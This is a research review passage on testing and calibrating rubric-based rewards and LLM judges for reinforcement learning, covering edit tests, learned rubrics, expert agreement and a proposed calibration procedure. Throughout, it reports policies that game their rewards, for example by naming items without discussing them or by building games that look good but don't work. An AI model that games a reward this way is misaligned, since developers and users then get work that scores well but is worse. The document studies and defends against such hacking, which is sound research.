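Measuring the fool rate for prompt-specific rubrics by attacking every HealthBench criterion 500 times would take about 24 million attempts, so a team would have to test a sample. An easier check is to edit ordinary answers and see how the reward changes. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* ran this check on an untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases. It compared the usual weighted sum of criteria with a reward that groups related criteria. An answer earns credit for a group only if it meets every criterion in the group and avoids a stated failure, such as delaying urgent care.

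| Edit to the answer | Weighted sum | Grouped criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Name a relevant item without discussing it | +7.3 | +2.2 |
| Recommend a needless, risky test | +0.3 | −5.8 |
| Delete the key advice | −0.9 | −2.2 |

Paraphrasing alone changed an answer's reward by about one point, so under the weighted sum, deleting the most important advice lowered the reward by no more than noise. Naming one extra item more than made up for the deletion.

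The training results were consistent with the test. Training on the weighted sum raised the policy's score on HealthBench's conversation-specific criteria from 26.6 to 32.1. On the physicians' consensus criteria, which the policy hadn't trained on, the score fell from 54.1 to 26.0. It fell only to 34.9 when the same criteria were grouped without rewording, and to 36.8 with the full method. In each case, a model graded the responses against the physicians' criteria. The grouping resembles one of Roy and colleagues' seven operations, which stops good marks elsewhere from compensating for a failed essential requirement. This is some evidence that such a repair helps in training, although the policy still scored far below its starting point.

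The edits didn't predict the outcome in every field. In science, naming an item earned no reward, but the score on a comparable measure still fell by 11.2 points. Adding correct but unrequested material raised the reward in both science and writing, yet the writing policy improved.

A similar test checks whether the verifier bases a mark on the right part of an answer. *MetaRubric* (2026) describes deleting the content that should have earned the mark and grading the answer again. The verifier sometimes still awards the mark, and removing this undeserved credit can reverse the sign of the answer's GRPO advantage.

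An audit should also test the rubric's wording. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that the text of a rubric alone predicts a judge's verdicts better than chance. Part of this may be harmless, since some requirements are harder to meet than others. To see how much the verdicts depend on phrasing, an auditor can reword a sample of criteria and mark the same answers again.

The verifier should mark these test answers exactly as it will in training. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) found that even leading models' marks on detailed criteria were considerably noisy. Marking several criteria at once saved effort but made the marks less accurate. Re-marking the starting policy's answers, as Mahmoud and colleagues did with their panel, would also show which marking errors the policy already benefits from.

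### What appears only during training

All of these tests use answers that exist before training, but the policy's answers change during training. In several of Lyu and colleagues' runs, a second trick overtook the first because the judge accepted it more often, even though its exposure had been low at the start. Exposure measured on the starting policy doesn't predict these later shifts, so a team still needs regular checks with a stronger grader during training, like those in Yang and colleagues' experiment.

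*MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes using both kinds of check when training agents. Before training, the developers repeatedly sent an agent to look for ways to cheat in the training tasks and fixed what it found. During training, they kept auditing the policy's work, since it might discover shortcuts that the earlier screening had missed, and an automatic grader removed the reward from confirmed hacks. Confirmed hacks stayed below 2% of attempts throughout. That figure excludes any hacks that the checks missed, which would also have kept their reward.

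## Calibrating rubrics and verifiers to human experts

Most audits of rubrics use a stronger model to decide which marks are correct. If that model has the same biases as the verifier, the audit will miss errors caused by those biases. *Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) instead used published expert writing as the standard and found that strong models usually preferred machine-written text.

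### Judges that preferred the machine's version

Li and colleagues at Meta took computer-science papers, removed one section, such as the abstract or the conclusion, and had a model write a replacement of about the same length. A judge read the rest of the paper and chose between the original section and the replacement, seeing each pair in both orders. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 both served as writers and judges. Depending on the combination of writer and judge, the judge preferred the model's section in 63.5% to 84.6% of comparisons.

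The judge's preference for the model's version grew stronger when it used rubrics that a model had written for each section, and it scored that version higher every time. These rubrics mostly listed claims, methods and results that the section had to convey. A good abstract leaves most of those out, so a model could score higher by packing the whole paper into one section. RubricHub's medical rubrics had a similar weakness because their criteria checked whether content was present, which rewarded coverage.

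The researchers treat these results as a failure of the judges, which assumes that the experts' sections were better than the models' sections. No human reader compared the two sets.

### Learning rubrics that favour the experts

Their remedy, which they call RL-XAR, changes the instructions that a model follows when it writes a rubric. They first pair each expert passage with a model's continuation of the same text. A model then writes a rubric from the surrounding text alone, and a judge uses it to score both passages. The instructions $m$ are better the larger the average gap in the experts' favour:

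$$\text{gap}(m) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[S\big(h_i, R_m(c_i)\big) - S\big(a_i, R_m(c_i)\big)\Big]$$

Here $c_i$ is the surrounding text, $R_m(c_i)$ is the rubric written from it, $h_i$ is the expert's passage, $a_i$ is the model's passage, and $S$ is the judge's score out of 10.

Next, another model, the optimizer, rewrites the instructions to widen the gap. It reads the average scores and the judge's short reasons for each pair, starting with the pairs where the expert did worst. The researchers prompt it to base improvements on genuine quality, not superficial tells, and a length limit keeps it from simply adding criteria. After several rounds, they keep the best version.

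This step used 32 sections from eight papers, and the check used 20 sections from five other papers. On the second group, the gap (the experts' average score minus the model's) went from −4.2 to a peak of +2.76. About three-quarters of the change came from lower scores for the model, whose average fell from 7.6 to 2.7, while the experts' average rose from 3.4 to 5.0. The learned instructions give the most weight to keeping within the section's purpose and count leaving things out as a strength.

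The researchers then train Qwen3.5-27B with GRPO, using a much larger Qwen model to apply the rubrics. The trained policy has different faults, so they learn new rubrics against it, train on all the rubrics collected so far, and repeat. In principle, the loop ends when the optimizer can't find a gap.

### Scores under the learned rubrics

For paper sections, the researchers learned three sets of rubrics and trained on the first two. GPT-5.6, which was not used in training, graded the results on a scale where the experts' originals score 10.

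| Writer | First rubrics | Second rubrics | Third rubrics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B, untrained | 8.1 | 10.4 | 8.4 |
| Trained on the first set | 11.0 | 7.0 | 8.4 |
| Trained on the first two sets | 11.3 | 10.4 | 9.6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 9.4 | 11.2 | 9.6 |
| GPT-5.6 | 8.5 | 11.5 | 9.4 |

The first round of training looks like reward hacking. The policy's score on the rubrics it trained on rose above the experts' score, but its score on the second set fell by 3.4 points and its score on the third didn't change. The optimizer wrote the second set to expose this policy's faults, which exaggerates the fall. But the untrained model did well on the same rubrics, so training introduced at least some of the faults.

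The policy's score on the third set rose from 8.4 to 9.6, level with Claude Opus 5.5. This is the best automatic evidence of improvement, because the policy hadn't trained on those rubrics.

The second set also shows how narrow learned rubrics can be. Eight of the ten models in the full comparison, including the untrained policy, scored above the experts on this set. Rubrics that expose one policy's faults can't necessarily be used to identify expert writing in general.

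Failing to find a gap wouldn't prove that a policy writes as well as the experts, because the optimizer may be too weak to find one. Of the three models tried as the optimizer, Kimi K2.6 and Claude Opus 5 found rubrics that favoured the experts, but Muse Spark 1.1, Meta's own model, struggled to. The result also depends on the judge. Using the learned rubrics for stories, the stronger judges preferred the human authors, while Qwen3.5-27B preferred the machine's text. In any case, a small gap remained when the paper experiment ended.

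The researchers ran one round for two other tasks. In continuing stories by prize-winning authors, the policy's score rose from 2.8 to 8.2, above every other model tested. In writing sections of Wikipedia articles, its score rose only from 2.7 to 4.0, while GPT-5.6 scored 8.9. Both tests used the training rubrics, so some of the gains may come from exploiting those rubrics.

### Thirty-eight human judgments

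Novaknown's *A Potential Solution to AI Slop* (2026) reports that Jason Weston announced on social media that he and his fellow researchers had solved "AI slop", a popular name for fluent but poor machine writing. According to the article, the claim rests on 38 human judgments, 18 of them by authors rating sections of their own papers.

In blind comparisons on their own papers, the researchers preferred the trained policy to the untrained one 16 times out of 18. For stories, which they also compared themselves, they preferred it 19 times out of 20. Results this uneven are very unlikely to be due to chance.

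The authors know their own papers well, but they presumably also knew what the rubrics rewarded. The fault they noticed most in the untrained policy's sections was trying to retell the whole paper, which is also the fault the learned rubrics penalize most heavily. An outside reader might have cared about something else. The comparisons also didn't include an expert's text or another company's model, so they are evidence that training improved this policy, but not that its writing is close to an expert's.

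### Whether expert writing is the right standard

The method assumes that the expert's passage is better in every pair. Human judgment gives some support to the choice of stories and Wikipedia articles, since the stories' writers had won Nobel or Pulitzer prizes and Wikipedia's editors had reviewed the articles. For papers, Muse Spark 1.1 rated 400 candidates and the researchers used the top 13, so the expert examples partly reflect a model's taste, even though the experiment was meant to correct models' taste.

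Experts' answers also don't always have the qualities experts say they want. Physicians' answers score poorly on HealthBench, so Tkachenko and colleagues didn't treat them as ideal answers. Rubrics learned from those answers might well reward brevity, while rubrics written by physicians reward completeness, and neither is obviously the right target.

A rubric could also widen the gap by rewarding signs that a human wrote the text. The researchers' best evidence against this comes from sorting papers by writing quality. The human advantage over GPT-5.6 was 1.39 points for high-quality papers, 0.95 for medium and 0.37 for low. A rubric that only detected human authorship would have favoured all three groups about equally. But even the low-quality papers had an advantage, so authorship may still account for some of the gap.

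The trained story writer gives more reason for caution.

| Feature of the stories | Human authors | Untrained | Trained on rubrics | Trained with style reward added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words per sentence | 17.08 | 13.44 | 27.09 | 19.73 |
| Paragraphs | 6.92 | 5.10 | 3.55 | 5.72 |
| Semicolons per 100 words | 0.91 | 0.15 | 1.44 | 0.93 |
| Rubric score | 10.0 | 2.8 | 8.2 | 8.2 |

Training on the rubrics doubled sentence length and raised semicolon use well above the human rate, which resembled an exaggerated literary style. To correct this, the researchers multiplied the rubric reward by a factor that measures how closely twelve such features match the human passage. This moved the features back towards human levels without changing the rubric score, so the rubrics apparently did not detect the difference. The correction is a sensible limit on drift, but it explicitly rewards signs of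 human authorship, which bad writing can also have.

Li and colleagues didn't run a more direct test, which would include pairs in which experts prefer the machine's passage. A rubric that measures quality should favour the machine's passage in those pairs.

### How closely verifiers agree with experts

Even a sound rubric needs a verifier that marks it as an expert would. Mahmoud and colleagues found that their panel of models agreed with experts about as well as experts usually agree with one another. Tkachenko and colleagues made a similar check with over 3,400 expert marks from ProfBench, a benchmark of professional questions. They report Cohen's kappa, which removes the agreement that would arise by chance:

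$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. Of the four verifiers, GPT-5 mini had the highest kappa, 0.581, though the others were close.

Tkachenko and colleagues also had non-experts mark 367 of the criteria. The non-experts agreed with the experts 64.0% of the time, where chance alone would give about 50%, so their kappa was only 0.281. GPT-5 mini agreed with the experts on 72.5% of the same criteria, with a kappa of 0.455. Human marks are therefore not automatically a better standard than a model's, and the people who mark specialist questions need to be specialists.

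A grader can also be consistent without being accurate. When the researchers repeated the grading, GPT-5 mini gave the same marks 97.2% of the time, but it agreed with the experts far less often.

*Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), a RAND study, tested models that give an answer one overall score. The models graded school essays, answers to biology questions, attempts to order DNA and responses to harmful requests, all of which had expert or human grades. The simplest method gave the model the whole rubric in one prompt. It reduced the average gap from the human score by 9 to 25 percentage points of the scale compared with baseline graders. The baselines used the same kind of prompt with weaker models, so the improvement comes mostly from using a stronger grader.

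Splitting the rubric into smaller criteria consistently gave worse results than simpler methods, which counts against the idea that smaller questions always make grading more reliable. But a model wrote the smaller criteria, and the target was an overall score, which favours methods that produce one. When the task already came with a list of required items, marking them one at a time had no consistent advantage, though it may help small models. The grader models were fairly old, such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Haiku. In a pilot with three non-experts per task, the best grader did at least as well as the people.

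### When the average is wrong but the ranking is right

A verifier can score outputs much higher than people do and still train a policy well. *CogEvol* (2026) describes models that generate interactive teaching pages. Their reward combines an automatic test of each page's buttons and other controls with scores from judges that look at the page. On 128 pages, the reward averaged 0.54 on a scale from 0 to 1, while human ratings averaged 0.25. GRPO would cancel a constant difference between the two, so their rank correlation of 0.749 matters more.

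That figure may make the reward look better than it is, because the sample mixed pages from a small, weak model with pages from a larger, stronger one. Telling the two groups apart is easier than ranking several pages that one policy made for the same prompt, as GRPO requires.

With an earlier prompt, the judge gave the top mark for scientific correctness to 91% of one model's pages, which left almost no signal to learn from. After the developers described what each grade should look like, that share fell to 3%, and the rank correlation of the full reward with human ratings rose from 0.711 to 0.749.

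The reward also differs from human ratings by design. It gave zero to 18 pages that failed the automatic test, although people gave 13 of them partial credit for their appearance. The developers accept this disagreement because a policy that earns partial credit for broken pages may learn to make more of them.

### Ordinary answers and optimised answers

All these figures describe a verifier's accuracy on a particular set of answers. Suppose a verifier is always right when an answer states a point clearly or leaves it out, and always wrong when an answer only hints at it. The table shows 100 criteria before and after a policy trains against this verifier.

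| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Stated clearly | 30 | 35 |
| Only hinted at | 5 | 40 |
| Left out | 65 | 25 |
| Agreement with experts | 95% | 60% |
| Criteria credited | 35 | 75 |
| Undeserved share of credits | 14% | 53% |

The verifier hasn't changed, but the answers have. A check before training would have found 95% agreement and missed the problem, because hints were rare. In general, agreement is

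$$\text{agreement} = \sum_k \pi_k\, a_k$$

where $\pi_k$ is the share of cases of type $k$ and $a_k$ is the verifier's accuracy on that type. Training increases $\pi_k$ for exactly those types where the verifier gives undeserved credit.

*CogEvol* reports that an earlier version of its reward was based only on screenshots of the pages. A policy trained on that reward learned to make games that looked good but didn't work. The games' scores fell by 9.7 points under the old reward, but by 36 points when the developers re-scored them with the new reward, which was also based on operating the controls. Screenshots may be a reasonable guide to the quality of ordinary pages, but they were not a reliable guide to pages made by a policy trained on them.

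### Admission tests

Researchers can also require a rubric to pass a test before they train on it. In *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, Bansal and colleagues at the investment company Vanguard trained a model to rewrite search queries. Experts graded about 100 rewrites by whether the retrieved documents answered the question, and explained their grades. The researchers turned these explanations into a rubric with four weighted criteria, such as keeping the user's intent.

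Before training, a judge using the rubric had to score strong query rewrites above weak ones and rank the rewrites in the same order as the experts. The weak rewrites included exact copies of the question and queries that failed to find the answer. Adding the rubric to the reward then improved retrieval, which was measured without a judge. The share of questions with a relevant document in the top three results rose from 71.9% to as much as 74.0%.

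The test requires few resources and would catch a rubric that ranks worse answers above better ones, but it is fairly easy to pass. The graded examples used to develop the rubric came from the same sample as those used to test it. The weak rewrites were also ordinary failures, whereas Roy and colleagues' proposed Verified Fool Rate uses answers written to deceive the judge. The researchers did not train a policy on a rubric that had failed the test, so it is unclear how much the test contributed.

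### When the experts disagree

Calibration can't be more precise than the experts' own agreement. Suppose a share $q$ of qualified experts would mark a criterion as met. Two of them, chosen at random, disagree with probability

$$2q(1-q)$$

and the best possible fixed mark agrees with a random expert with probability $\max(q, 1-q)$. If 70% of experts would credit an answer, two experts disagree 42% of the time, and no verifier can match more than 70% of them. A verifier that agrees more closely with one particular expert on such criteria has learned that person's habits.

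Researchers usually handle disagreement between experts by averaging their grades. Dev and colleagues used the average of three experts' grades as the ground truth for their biology questions, but warned that human graders also make mistakes. Averaging works well when the disagreement comes from slips of attention, but less well when the experts want different things, as the surgeons and family doctors did in Nagar and colleagues' study.

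A reward could reflect disagreement by giving a contested criterion partial credit equal to the share of experts who would accept it. A developer could also drop the criterion or write separate rubrics for different readers. None of the studies here tested these options. All three options require several experts to mark the same answers, because Borgohain and Mariathas found no good way to predict which criteria physicians would disagree about.

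### A calibration procedure

The studies together suggest a procedure, though nobody has tested all of it in a single training run.

| Step | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| Several experts mark a sample of answers, criterion by criterion | Tested on fixed answers by Tkachenko and colleagues and Mahmoud and colleagues |
| The rubric and verifier must rank known good and bad answers correctly | Used by Bansal and colleagues, without a comparison run that skipped it |
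| Experts mark fresh answers from the policy during training | Proposed; Li and colleagues used fresh answers to learn new rubrics, but models marked them |
| Experts compare whole answers without seeing the rubric | Tested after training by Goel and colleagues, and on a small scale by Li and colleagues; proposed as a regular check |
| Experts mark again when the policy, verifier or rubric changes | Proposed; the *CogEvol* developers re-score earlier models automatically whenever the reward changes |

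The first step should count wrong credits and wrong refusals separately, since a policy can exploit only the credits. During training, experts should mainly look at criteria that the verifier has recently begun to credit, where exploitation would show up first. Estimating a share $p$ of undeserved credits to within a margin $\varepsilon$, with 95% confidence, takes about

$$n = \frac{1.96^2\,p(1-p)}{\varepsilon^2}$$

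independent marks. For a share near 30% and a margin of 5 points, that is about 320, and more if many of the marks come from the same few answers. The experts should also see some criteria that the verifier rejected, because a verifier can be too strict as well.

Re-marking matters even if the verifier stays the same, as the example with hints shows. Bansal and colleagues also advise retesting a rubric when the subject, the documents or the group of experts changes. A team that replaces the verifier needs to re-score its earlier models before comparing them with new ones. When Tkachenko and colleagues scored one trained policy's HealthBench answers with three verifiers, the results ranged from 0.57 to 0.74, although all three gave that policy a higher score than the policy trained on a rival method's rubrics.

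If the experts accept the verifier's credits but still prefer answers from before training, the team needs to change the rubric, not the verifier.
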